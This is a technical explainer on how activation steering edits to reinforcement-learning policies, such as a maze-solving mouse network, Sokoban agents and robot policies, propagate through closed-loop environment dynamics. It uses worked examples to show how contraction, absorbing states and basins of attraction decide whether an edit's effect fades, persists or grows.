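# How environment dynamics make the effect of a steering edit fade, persist or grow

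## Steering edits and the loop between policy and environment

A steering edit changes a trained neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while the network runs. It doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training. Researchers use steering edits to alter the behaviour of game-playing agents, robots and language models without retraining them. When the network acts in an environment, an edit changes its actions, the actions change the environment, and the changed environment provides the network's next input. Whether the edit's effect fades, persists or grows therefore depends on the environment as well as the network.

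### A mouse in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is some of the earliest work of this kind on an agent. It studied a network of 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to move a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and headed for the top-right corner in others.

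The *state* is the full situation at one step, which in the maze means the walls, the mouse's position and the cheese's position. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent, here moving up, down, left or right, or doing nothing. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *transition rule*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s. In the maze this rule involves no chance, so a step towards a free square always puts the mouse there. For a robot, the rule has to cover friction, slipping objects and everything else outside the policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses this rule to represent the whole environment mathematically.

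An *episode* is one run from start to finish. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in the episode, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards weighted less. In the maze, reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

Policy and transition rule take turns:

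s₀ → a₀ → s₁ → a₁ → s₂ → …

In the *closed loop*, each action depends on the current state, and each new state depends on the last state and the last action. Suppose a researcher makes an edit that changes a₀, then removes the edit. The network is back to its *base policy*, the trained policy without any edit, but it now acts from a different s₁ and may choose a different a₁ for that reason alone. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) edit the activations of a policy that flies groups of small drones. They say what sets robots apart is that an edit affects the present action and, through it, what the robot will observe later.

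### Two ways to make an edit

Cut a network at some layer. The layers before the cut turn the observation into a list of activations x, and the layers after it turn x into action probabilities. A steering edit swaps x for an altered x′ and lets the remaining layers run as usual. There are two common recipes:

- add a vector: x′ = x + αv, where v is a fixed direction and α sets the strength
- set a value: x′ⱼ = c for one chosen activation j, with the others left as they were

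Mini and colleagues tried both. For the first, they built a "cheese vector" by running the network twice on the same maze with the mouse on its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. In a blog post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023) work through a toy case with two activations instead of the real 32,768. If the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). If the activations at a later square are (4, 2), subtracting the vector gives (3, 1).

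They then subtracted this one vector at every step of the episode. On the starting square, this gives back the no-cheese activations by construction. That is no longer guaranteed once the mouse has moved, but the edit still worked. Over 100 mazes, it sharply lowered the probability of turning towards the cheese at the *decision square*, the fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Random numbers of similar size instead made the policy somewhat incoherent, so damage to the network alone does not explain the result. Oddly, adding the cheese vector did not produce a comparable increase in the probability of turning towards the cheese.

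The second method was even cruder. The edited layer has 128 channels, each a grid of activations that roughly lines up with the layout of the maze. Eleven of these channels have high values wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position of a chosen square, and the mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

Adding a vector shifts the activations by the same amount in every state, whereas setting xⱼ to c shifts it by c − xⱼ, which varies with the state. Even a constant shift can affect behaviour differently in different states because, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the result depends on the activations already present and on how the later layers process them.

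Researchers have since applied both methods to much larger models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) fixed small groups of neurons at a constant value in models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, fixing groups related to "fast" produced larger arm movements than fixing groups related to "slow". In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) added a fixed vector at the position of one word in the instruction. At twice its natural length, the vector made a simulated robot carry out a different instruction's task in 8 to 10 of every 10 runs, while random vectors of the same length never did.

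### Pulse edits and sustained edits

Edits also differ in duration. A *pulse edit* acts for only one or a few steps. A *sustained edit*, like the cheese vector or the edits of Perales Valdes and Garg, acts at every step of the episode.

An intervention can combine a sustained edit with a temporary one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. To make the agent take the longer of two routes, they added a vector representing "the agent will never step here" along the short route at every step. They also added a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, and stopped adding it once the agent had moved onto that square. With both vectors added at the network's last layer, the agent took the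 long route in 98.8% of trials. In a second set of levels, where a box had to travel the long route, the success rate was 80.6%.

Researchers can also wait to apply an edit until something goes wrong. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) let an unedited navigation policy drive a real robot until an operator judged that it had committed to a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop. They then added a vector at the first token of the model's output to push the model to reason explicitly before choosing a move. Success over more than 40 trials rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. All of the extra successes came from runs that had already failed, and the study did not test giving the unedited policy more time, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

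If behaviour is still different long after a pulse has ended, something must have carried the difference forward. In the maze, that can only be the environment, because the network has no memory from one step to the next. The Sokoban agent does have such memory, so its network could also carry the effect of an edit forward. When an edit is sustained, a lasting change in behaviour doesn't show that anything carried the effect forward, because the edit itself may still be causing the change.

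### Effects on one step and effects on a whole episode

The *per-step effect* of an edit is how far it moves the distribution over actions in a given state. One measure is the total variation distance,

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π′(a | s) − π(a | s)|,

where π is the base policy and π′ the edited one. If the base policy turns towards the cheese with probability 0.7 and towards the corner with probability 0.3, and the edit makes these 0.4 and 0.6, the distance is 0.3. The other usual measure is the KL divergence, Σₐ π′(a | s) log(π′(a | s) / π(a | s)), which comes to about 0.19 here and grows very large when an edit favours actions that the base policy almost never takes.

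The *trajectory-level effect* is how much the edit changes the route, the chance of success or the return over the whole episode. It can't be determined from the per-step effect alone. At the fork just described, if the mouse never turns back, a shift of 0.3 lowers its chance of reaching the cheese by 30 percentage points. In a plain corridor, a shift of the same size could make a mouse that always stepped forward do nothing with probability 0.3 at each step. The mouse would then take about 14 steps on average to cover ten squares, instead of 10, but it would still arrive.

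Mini and colleagues found something similar when they overwrote the eleven cheese-tracking channels with values from other random mazes. The action probabilities changed by an average of only 1.26% across every free square of 30 mazes. At decision squares in a separate set of 200 mazes, values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but an average over all squares would have been a poor guide to where the mouse ended up.

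Their score for the redirected mouse needs the same care. For each target square they took the shortest route from the start, multiplied the edited policy's probabilities for the t actions along it, and took the t-th root:

score = (π′(a₀ | s₀) × π′(a₁ | s₁) × … × π′(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

With the cheese removed from the maze, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The score is a typical probability per step, not the chance of arrival. If every step of a ten-step route had probability 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a mistake about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so about 2.6% of the time, so a 7% gain per step doubles the chance of a perfect walk. The chance of arriving eventually is higher than the chance of a perfect walk, because the mouse can step back after a mistake. How much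 higher depends on what the edited policy does off the route.

The edit worked less well for targets farther from the path between the start, at the bottom left, and the top-right corner. The score fell from roughly 0.9 on that path to below 0.3 at a distance of 25 steps. Turner and colleagues also show one maze in which the edit hardly worked anywhere. On average the edit still raised the score at every distance, though moving the actual cheese to the target did better than any edit. A plausible explanation is that the base policy's tendency to head for the corner works against the edit at each step, and a distant target leaves more steps at which that tendency can override the edit.

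Robotics has the same gap between single actions and outcomes, although most of the evidence compares whole policies rather than activation edits. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) includes a test of six versions of a Google robot policy, in which accuracy on recorded actions correlated only weakly with real success (r = 0.308 on average). *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) found that, across 27 policies, error at the critical moments correlated more strongly with success (−0.74) than error averaged over all time steps (−0.56). Oliveira Makowski and colleagues blurred the stored images that navigation models use. With 90% of the images blurred, CorrectNav's success fell only from 56% to 36%, even though its individual decisions changed a good deal. AwareVLN's decisions changed less, but its success fell from 58% to 16%.

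An experiment captures an edit's effect through the full loop between policy and environment only if the edited actions are executed. In one robot experiment, Häon and colleagues computed the "slow" and "fast" actions at every step but executed only the unedited one, so they measured the edit's effect at each step without feedback from the environment. In another, they steered how high the arm lifted a toy, and the robot executed the edited actions, so the height it reached was a result of the full loop.

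### What can become of an effect

A mouse in a maze can undo most of its moves by walking back, so a wrong turn usually adds only a few steps. But reaching the cheese ends the episode, and no later action can change the result. The same edit may therefore have no lasting effect in a corridor but decide the outcome two squares from the cheese. The effect of steering also varied between robot runs in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), where the edits aimed to move a policy's activations towards those of successful runs. Among the steered runs that still failed, some kept part of the shift to the end, while others returned fully to the course of an unedited failure.

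The effect of a steering edit can fade if the environment draws different trajectories together (contraction) or if the policy corrects its own mistakes. It can persist if the changed action leads to a state the system never leaves (an absorbing state), as when the mouse reaches the cheese. It can grow in a chaotic environment, where a tiny difference between two runs multiplies until nobody can predict either run's course.

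## How a changed action becomes a changed trajectory

What happens after a changed action usually depends partly on chance, so the *state distribution* is easier to track than any single run. This distribution gives the probability that the system is in each state at a given step.

### The gap between edited and unedited runs

The policy and the transition rule together fix the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one turn of the closed loop:

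M(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

Let M′ be the same quantity for the edited policy π′. Write dₜ for the state distribution at step t under the base policy and d′ₜ for the distribution under the edited one, with both starting from the same d₀. One turn of the unedited loop takes dₜ to dₜM, which is shorthand for multiplying the probability of each state by the probability of moving from it to s′ and adding up. The edited loop takes d′ₜ to d′ₜM′. Subtract one from the other, add and subtract d′ₜM, and the gap between the two distributions becomes

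d′ₜ₊₁ − dₜ₊₁ = (d′ₜ − dₜ) M + d′ₜ (M′ − M)

The first term is the existing gap, carried forward by the unedited loop. The second is the change the edit adds at this step. The equation is exact for an edit of any size. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (2024) gives the unrolled form, where the gap after n steps is the sum of the changes added at each step, each carried forward through the remaining steps.

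Measured by total variation, the second term (the new change) is never larger than the per-step effect TV(s) averaged over the states the edited policy has reached. It can be smaller, because different actions sometimes lead to the same next state. After a pulse edit ends, the second term is zero and only the carried gap remains, so whether the effect fades, persists or grows depends only on how that gap changes from step to step.

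Suppose a mouse wanders between two rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.1 at each step. A pulse edit raises the probability of finding it in the right-hand room by 0.3. One step later the gap is 0.24, because 0.03 of the extra probability on the right has moved left and 0.03 less has moved right from the left-hand room. After ten steps the gap is about 0.03. If someone locks the door just after the pulse, the gap stays at 0.3.

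Total variation ignores how far apart two states are. If nothing in the system is random, two drones a millimetre apart have a total variation of 1, the maximum, and so do two drones a kilometre apart. Carrying two distributions through the same loop can never increase the total variation between them, so a carried gap never grows by this measure. Detecting growth requires a measure that accounts for distance. *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance* (2015) uses Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

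### A system with a single number

The simplest system in which distance matters has one number as its state:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + uₜ

For a drone, x could be the sideways distance from its planned path and u an extra push from a steering edit. The value of a reflects both the environment and the base policy's own corrections. If wind and momentum alone would multiply the distance by 1.1 at each step, and the base policy steers back by 0.2x, then a = 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

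Subtracting the unedited run from the edited one eliminates x. The gap g between the runs follows the same rule, gₜ₊₁ = a gₜ + uₜ, which is a simple case of the recursion above. With a push of 0.01, a pulse leaves a gap of 0.01 × aⁿ after n further steps. A sustained edit that has acted for n steps leaves a gap of 0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

| a | Gap 50 steps after a pulse | Gap after 50 steps of a sustained edit |
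|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.00005 | about 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | about 1.17 | about 11.6 |

The same pulse leaves a gap more than 20,000 times larger in the last row than in the first. At a = 0.9, the effect of the sustained edit doesn't fade, because each step adds a new push, but it levels off at 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. At a = 1, earlier pushes don't decay, so the gap grows linearly.

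At a = 1.1 the gap grows exponentially, but the system is not chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow while the state stays within bounds, whereas here x itself grows without limit. The gap is also predictable, because anyone who knows a can calculate its size and direction at any step.

Real edits may not satisfy the convenient assumption of a constant push. Suppose a sustained edit weakens the drone's correction from 0.2x to 0.05x. The edited loop then multiplies the edited drone's distance, x′, by 1.05 at each step, and the new change at each step is 0.15x′. The recursion still holds, but the new changes keep growing. A base loop that shrinks differences therefore limits the effect of a pulse, but does not by itself limit the effect of a sustained edit.

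### From changed states to changed return

A gap in the state distribution may or may not matter for the task. To connect the two, let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the base policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the base policy's own choices. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse an action is than what the base policy would do on average. For an episode of fixed length, in which Q and V also depend on the steps remaining, the edit changes the expected return J by

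J(π′) − J(π) = Σₜ Σₛ d′ₜ(s) Σₐ [π′(a | s) − π(a | s)] Aₜ(s, a)

The edit's total effect is the sum, over the states the edited policy visits, of the changes in action probabilities, each weighted by that action's advantage. This is the performance difference identity, which *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) credits to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

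For a steering edit, the term for step k in the proof is exactly the difference in expected return between applying the edit for the first k steps and applying it for k + 1. Both runs reach step k with the same distribution, d′ₖ. Only the second run is still edited at that step, and both follow the base policy afterwards. Adding up the terms for all steps gives the difference in expected return between no edit and a sustained edit.

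At the earlier fork in the cheese maze, an edit lowers the probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.7 to 0.4. If the route to the cheese is worth 10 and the route to the corner 0, then V = 7 before the edit. The advantage is +3 for turning towards the cheese and −7 for turning towards the corner, so the edit contributes 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 7 = −3. In a corridor leading to the same cheese, an edit that makes the mouse pause with probability 0.3 contributes nothing if later rewards count in full. If each step of delay takes 1% off the reward, it contributes −0.03, a hundredth as much as the edit at the fork.

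The identity averages over the edited policy's states, but researchers often have many recordings of the base policy and few of the edited one, so it is easy to average over the wrong states. An example from Kakade and Langford shows how wrong an estimate from base-policy recordings can be. Fifty states lie in a row with the goal at the right-hand end, and two of the three actions move the agent left. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal from the far left. If an edit makes the policy always move right, it reaches the goal early in an episode of a few hundred steps. About half of its total gain comes from the move that reaches the goal, a quarter from the move before that, and so on. The base policy almost never visits those states, and in the states it does visit, every action has an advantage close to zero.

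The problem is milder for weak edits. Kakade and Langford considered a policy that follows π′ with probability α and the base policy π otherwise. For small α, the change in return is proportional to α and depends only on advantages in the states π visits, with an error of order α². A weak activation edit should behave similarly wherever the network responds smoothly. At full strength (α = 1), when later rewards lose 1% of their weight per step, Kakade and Langford's lower bound on the change in return is always negative, even if the edit looks beneficial in every state π visits often. They add that a two-state example attains the bound.

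*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) states the identity the other way round. Applied to the present case, its version averages over the base policy's states, but Q is calculated with the *edited* policy acting afterwards. This version requires the edited policy's returns instead of its state distribution, so neither form can be evaluated from recordings of the base policy alone.

### States where the choice of action matters

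The weights in the identity differ widely between states. The *criticality* of a state is how much the choice of action there changes the expected return. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2019) illustrates it with a shooting game in which the agent has only one bullet. Every state is critical until the agent fires. Its actions then have no effect, so the criticality is zero even though the outcome is still unknown.

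For steering, the simplest measure of how much the choice of action matters in a state is the range of Q, the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. An edit with per-step effect TV(s) moves that much probability from some actions to others, and each unit of probability moved changes the expected return by at most the range. A visit to state s therefore contributes at most TV(s) times the range to the total effect. At the fork this gives 0.3 × 10 = 3, which equals the loss worked out above. If the range is small in every state, the total effect is small too. The bounds in "Recoverable mistakes and policies that correct them" rely on this.

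Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, instead measure how critical a state is by the variance of Q over all actions. They tested this on a 121-square maze where a column of cliffs with a single gap separates the start from the goal. The gap was the most critical square by this measure. A narrow doorway without cliffs would score lower, because an agent that takes a wrong turn there can walk back and try again.

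Both measures need Q, which researchers usually have to estimate with another neural network. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by replaying from saved states. They define the true criticality at step t as the expected loss of return when n random actions replace the agent's own, and estimate it as follows:

1. Run the agent to step t and save the state of the simulator.
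2. Let the agent continue normally for h steps and record the discounted reward.
3. Reload the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the agent, and record the reward over the same h steps.
4. Repeat step 3 until the average is precise enough, and subtract it from the result of step 2.

The horizon h depends on how quickly future rewards are discounted. At a discount of 1% per step, h must be 459 steps to leave out only 1% of the effect. If the environment itself is random, step 2 needs repeating as well.

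In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, a single random action usually did the agent very little harm, whereas 16 in a row usually hurt it. Grushin and colleagues also tried a substitute measure that needs no replay, the gap between the agent's highest and lowest log-probabilities for an action. This gap was a noisy guide, and in Pong it was too low in some situations that mattered. They were still able to convert it into a *safety margin*, an estimate of how many random actions the agent could tolerate at a given moment. The 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses in Beamrider.

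These figures describe random actions, but a steering edit is not random. It may push towards the one harmful action in a state or towards a harmless one. Replacing the random actions in step 3 with n steps of the edited policy would measure the effect of that particular pulse. The section "Measuring what becomes of an edit" covers paired experiments of this kind.

### Steering at the branching point

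In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tested steering edits in a gridworld where the agent's path depends almost entirely on one choice, between an upper and a lower route from the start to the goal. They trained a small network only to reach the goal, and it took the upper route with probability 0.43. Then they looked for a vector that would make the network prefer the upper route when added at every step.

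The obvious contrastive method averages the activations over runs that took the upper route and over runs that took the lower route, then subtracts one average from the other. Steering with this difference left the probability at 0.41. Two more elaborate methods that also learn from activations on the two routes reached 0.49 and 0.45, and a random vector reached 0.45. The paper's own method, policy gradient steering, raised the probability to about 0.80 while changing the action probabilities by an average KL divergence of only about 0.1.

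The contrastive vector failed because it encoded states that the agent reached after the choice. This network has no memory, so its activations on the starting square depend only on what it observes there and are identical whether the run then goes up or down. The averages over whole runs differ only because the runs later pass through different squares. The resulting vector represents being on the upper route, and adding it at the start did not make the network choose that route. The cheese vector of Mini and colleagues avoided this problem because it compared observations from the same square with and without cheese.

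Policy gradient steering starts from the actions instead. For each action in a set of sample runs, it computes the direction in activation space that would make that action more likely, and weights this direction by the reward that followed:

v = average of (Gₜ − b) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here h is the activations, oₜ is the observation, Gₜ is the later reward (+1 for finishing by the upper route, −1 for the lower) and b is a baseline such as the average reward. On the starting square, the activations are the same, but the direction that favours "up" differs from the one that favours "down". One sample run per route was enough to raise the probability of the upper route to 0.82.

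The action probabilities from that last test illustrate criticality. On the starting square, the vector raised the probability of "up" from 0.42 to 0.73 and lowered that of "down" from 0.54 to 0.19. This shift, a total variation of about 0.35, largely decided the route. Along the top row, the vector changed almost nothing. In the top-right corner, it lowered the probability of the correct move by about 0.18, from 0.93 to 0.75. But most of the wrong moves there presumably just bump into the edge of the grid, and the average path grew only from 4.36 to 4.51 steps.

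Poupart and colleagues also steered teams in a football simulator, which is useful because a gridworld this small could be a special case. One team completed an average of 6 passes per match without an edit and about 30 with a vector that rewarded passing. A random vector that changed the action probabilities by a similar amount (a KL divergence of 0.11, compared with 0.12 for the passing vector) left the average at 5.6. Pass counts varied a lot from match to match, but the size of the per-step effect cannot explain such a large difference between the two vectors.

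### Effects carried in memory

In a policy with memory, like the Sokoban agent, the effect of an edit can carry over to later steps through the memory as well as through the environment. A *recurrent* policy keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates it at every step from the previous hidden state and the new observation.

The recursion for the gap still holds for a policy with memory if we treat that memory and the environment's state as one joint state. *Time-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Stateful Policies* (2023) proves the matching performance difference identity, in which the advantage depends on the memory as well as the environment.

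*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that memory can carry an effect. Its agent moves through mazes of 10 × 10 squares and sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze but keeps its memory. It typically needed about 250 steps to settle on the best path. When the researchers copied the hidden state from a settled run into the agent once, at the start of a fresh run, the typical time fell to about 50 steps. The environment was in its usual starting state, so at first only the memory could make the difference. After the first changed move, the agent's position could carry part of the effect too.

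Two further tests examined which part of the memory was responsible. Li and colleagues had found the combinations of hidden-state values that correlate most closely with the shape of the agent's path. Keeping only these combinations and replacing the rest with random numbers preserved the full gain. Randomising only these combinations brought the time back to about 250 steps. The benefit therefore came from specific content in the memory, not merely from disturbing it.

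Not every change to an agent's memory lasts, though. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state of an agent that had settled, the hidden state soon returned to its earlier repeating pattern in mazes, but took much longer to do so in two arcade-style games with moving opponents or prey. Plausibly, the noise left the memory close enough to its old pattern to return to it, whereas the transplanted state already belonged to a stable pattern.

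Other kinds of memory can also redirect behaviour. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), an agent compresses its experience into a short summary, which it rewrites every 32 steps from the old version and the latest records. Swapping in the summary from another task steered the agent towards that task. Each summary feeds into the next, so the influence of a swapped summary can outlast the records that were current at the time.

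A changed memory can also change a robot's movements without changing the choice it makes. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) gave robot policies the same present input with two different memories. In one task, the robot had to move blocks between trays, and the right tray depended on what had happened earlier. At the decision they examined, every pair of memories produced different movements, yet both memories in each pair led to the same choice of tray. In a separate test, they replaced the stored history partway through ordinary runs, and the robot's later behaviour shifted towards the new content.

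## Contracting dynamics and effects that fade

A closed loop *contracts* if it brings any two runs closer together at every step. Write F(s) for the state that follows s when the base policy acts, and d(s, r) for the distance between two states. If nothing in the system is random, the loop contracts when

d(F(s), F(r)) ≤ ρ d(s, r) for all states s and r,

where ρ, the *contraction factor*, is a number below one.

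Contraction is a stronger property than always reaching the same goal. Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues (2024), in *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery*, compare two kinds of robot policy that imitate demonstrated movements. From an unfamiliar starting point, both reach the target, but only the contracting policy closely follows the demonstrated path on the way. Their definition is slightly looser than the one above, because it lets the gap widen for a while as long as it stays below a constant times a decaying exponential. They also present a network whose dynamics are contracting for any weights, so imperfect training can't destroy the property. That guarantee covers only the choice of weights, so it does not automatically extend to steering edits.

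### Why a pulse fades and a sustained edit does not

Let gₜ be the distance between an edited run and an unedited one at step t. Once a pulse edit ends, both runs follow F, so gₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ gₜ. After n more steps, the distance is at most ρⁿ times what it was when the pulse ended.

For a sustained edit, write F′ for the edited loop. Suppose that, from every state, one edited step lands within ε of where an unedited step would have landed. If the edited run is at x′ and the unedited run at x, then

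gₜ₊₁ = d(F′(x′), F(x)) ≤ d(F′(x′), F(x′)) + d(F(x′), F(x)) ≤ ε + ρ gₜ

Starting from no gap and repeating this n times gives

gₙ ≤ ε (1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹) ≤ ε / (1 − ρ)

If an edit moves a robot hand by 1 cm in one step and ρ = 0.8, the effect of a pulse falls below 1 mm within 11 steps, and a sustained edit displaces the hand by at most 5 cm. With ρ = 0.95, the pulse's effect may take 45 steps to fall that far, and the sustained edit can displace the hand by up to 20 cm.

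The effect of a pulse fades, but a sustained edit typically shifts the steady state for as long as the edit lasts. When the edit ends, the remaining gap decays as it does after a pulse.

The proof requires only the base loop to contract. If the edited loop doesn't contract, the edited run still stays within ε / (1 − ρ) of the unedited one, but it may wander within that range instead of settling. The bound ε on the edit's effect must hold in every state, which is a demanding requirement. The weakened drone correction from the earlier example fails it because its effect grows with the drone's distance from its path.

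### Random dynamics

*Perturbations of Markov Chains* proves both claims for random systems, with Wasserstein distance between state distributions in place of distance between states. The simplest case treats any two different states as being at distance 1, which turns Wasserstein distance into total variation. The contraction factor is then the *Dobrushin coefficient*:

δ = the largest value of TV(M(· | s), M(· | r)) over all pairs of states s and r

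If δ = 0, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. If δ = 1 in a system with finitely many states, some pair of states has no possible next state in common. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the edited and unedited next-state distributions from any single state. When δ is below one, the edited and unedited systems' *stationary distributions*, which give the share of time a system spends in each state in the long run, differ by at most ε / (1 − δ).

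For the mouse that changes rooms with probability 0.1, δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the bound is five times ε. The exact answer is also easy to calculate. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) gives the stationary distribution of any such two-state system. A mouse that moves right with probability p and left with probability q spends a fraction p / (p + q) of its time on the right.

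| Chance of changing rooms, unedited | Edited chance, left to right | Edited chance, right to left | Bound on the shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bound overestimates the shift in the first row because the edit acts in only one room, and it is exact in the second, where the edit acts in both. The edit in the last row is ten times weaker than the one above it, but it shifts the long-run distribution just as far because each change takes ten times as long to fade.

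The one-step coefficient is useless in a maze, because mice in opposite corners share no possible next square, so δ = 1. Mao and Song (2020), in *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains*, instead compare the distributions after N steps, with N large enough for them to overlap. Their bound is 2Nε / (1 − δ), where δ is now the N-step coefficient. This bound applies to many more systems, but it is very loose when N is large, and even in the two-room example it is twice the bound above.

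The bound depends strongly on the environment's layout. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring, where the system can only step to a neighbouring state, with a star, where it can reach any state from any other in two steps. On the ring, the factor multiplying ε grows in proportion to the number of states, until the bound no longer rules anything out. On the star, this factor doesn't depend on the number of states.

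Small edits can have large long-run effects on the ring, so its sensitivity is not just a weakness of the bound. Suppose a mouse wanders round a ring of 100 squares, stepping each way with probability 0.25, and an edit changes the probabilities to 0.26 towards one chosen square and 0.24 away from it. The per-step effect is only 0.01, but in the long run the mouse spends about 4% of its time on the chosen square instead of 1%, and about 50 times as much time there as on the square opposite. This difference takes on the order of a thousand steps to develop, so a short episode would show little of it.

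### Directions in which nothing fades

Many systems contract in some directions but not in others. For example, a walking robot's policy may control its gait without observing where the robot is on the floor. If someone moves the robot a metre to the left, it walks exactly as before, but a metre to the left. Its position is a *neutral direction*, which means the loop neither shrinks nor magnifies a difference in position.

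Suppose a pulse edit shortens the robot's next stride by 5 cm, and the shortfall then shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per stride as the gait recovers. The gait returns to normal, but the robot ends up 5 + 4 + 3.2 + … = 25 cm behind where it would have been. A sustained edit that permanently shortens the stride leaves it further behind with every step. A recording of only the joint angles would show the effect of the pulse fading and miss the lasting change in position. If the robot were walking towards a marker it could see, the policy could correct its position too, and position would no longer be a neutral direction.

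Measurements on simulated robot arms suggest that disturbances often persist in this way. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) disturbed the movement part of a single action in twelve manipulation tasks, by about as much as a trained policy's typical error. The arm then either replayed the remaining actions without reacting or followed the policy, which chose a new action at every step using the same random numbers as in an undisturbed run. Goyal fitted an exponential rate to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs over the following steps. A state counted as contracting if the fitted rate was clearly enough to at least halve the gap over the fitting window, and as expanding if it was enough to at least double it.

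Over 24 steps of replayed actions, at most 5.5% of states in any task were contracting and between 3% and 31% were expanding. The rest, at least two thirds in every task, were neither, mostly because their rate of expansion or contraction was close to zero rather than uncertain. Letting the policy react often removed clear growth, but only 3 to 88 states per task showed clear contraction.

These figures depend on how many steps were measured. The gap typically rose during the first few steps and then levelled off. In a task where the arm lifts a cube, 70% of the states from human demonstrations were expanding over 8 steps, but only 21% over 24 steps. A longer window might also have captured slower corrections by the policy.

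Goyal disturbed actions rather than activations. But in a policy without memory, a one-step activation pulse that changed the action by the same amount in the same direction would have the same consequences. On this evidence, it would be unwise to assume that the effect of a pulse on a robot arm fades within a second or two.

### Large edits and other basins of attraction

Contraction is often only local. A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which a system settles into the same long-run behaviour, and a system can have several. A simple example is

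xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.2 (xₜ − xₜ³)

This system has steady states at 1 and −1. Very close to either one, gaps shrink to about 0.6 times their size at each step. The boundary between the two basins is at 0, where gaps grow by a factor of 1.2 per step.

If x starts at 1, a pulse of 0.9 moves it down to 0.1, but within 20 steps x is back within 0.02 of 1, so the pulse has almost no lasting effect. A pulse of 1.1 moves x to −0.1 instead. After 20 steps x is within 0.02 of −1, which leaves a permanent gap of 2.

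Sustained edits can also push x across the boundary. If an edit subtracts 0.07 at every step, x settles at about 0.71 and returns to 1 when the edit stops. If the edit subtracts 0.08, no steady state remains on the right. After roughly 100 steps x is near −1.16, and when the edit stops it moves to −1 and stays there. A test at a slightly lower strength would therefore not reveal this lasting change, and neither would a test at full strength that ended after 50 steps.

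### Whether the edited loop still contracts

A sustained edit changes the loop, and the changed loop may not contract. Suppose the environment adds the action to what the next state would otherwise have been, and let e(x) be the edit's change to the action in state x. Then the edited loop is F′(x) = F(x) + e(x). If the values of e at any two states differ by at most κ times the distance between those states, the edited loop has a contraction factor of at most ρ + κ.

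The loop therefore still contracts as long as κ < 1 − ρ. A constant push, however large, has κ = 0 and doesn't change the contraction factor. For the weakened drone correction, κ is 0.15, which exceeds its loop's limit of 0.1. Whether the loop still contracts depends on how quickly the edit's effect changes from one state to the next. This is hard to judge from the states the base policy normally visits, because they may not vary in the relevant direction.

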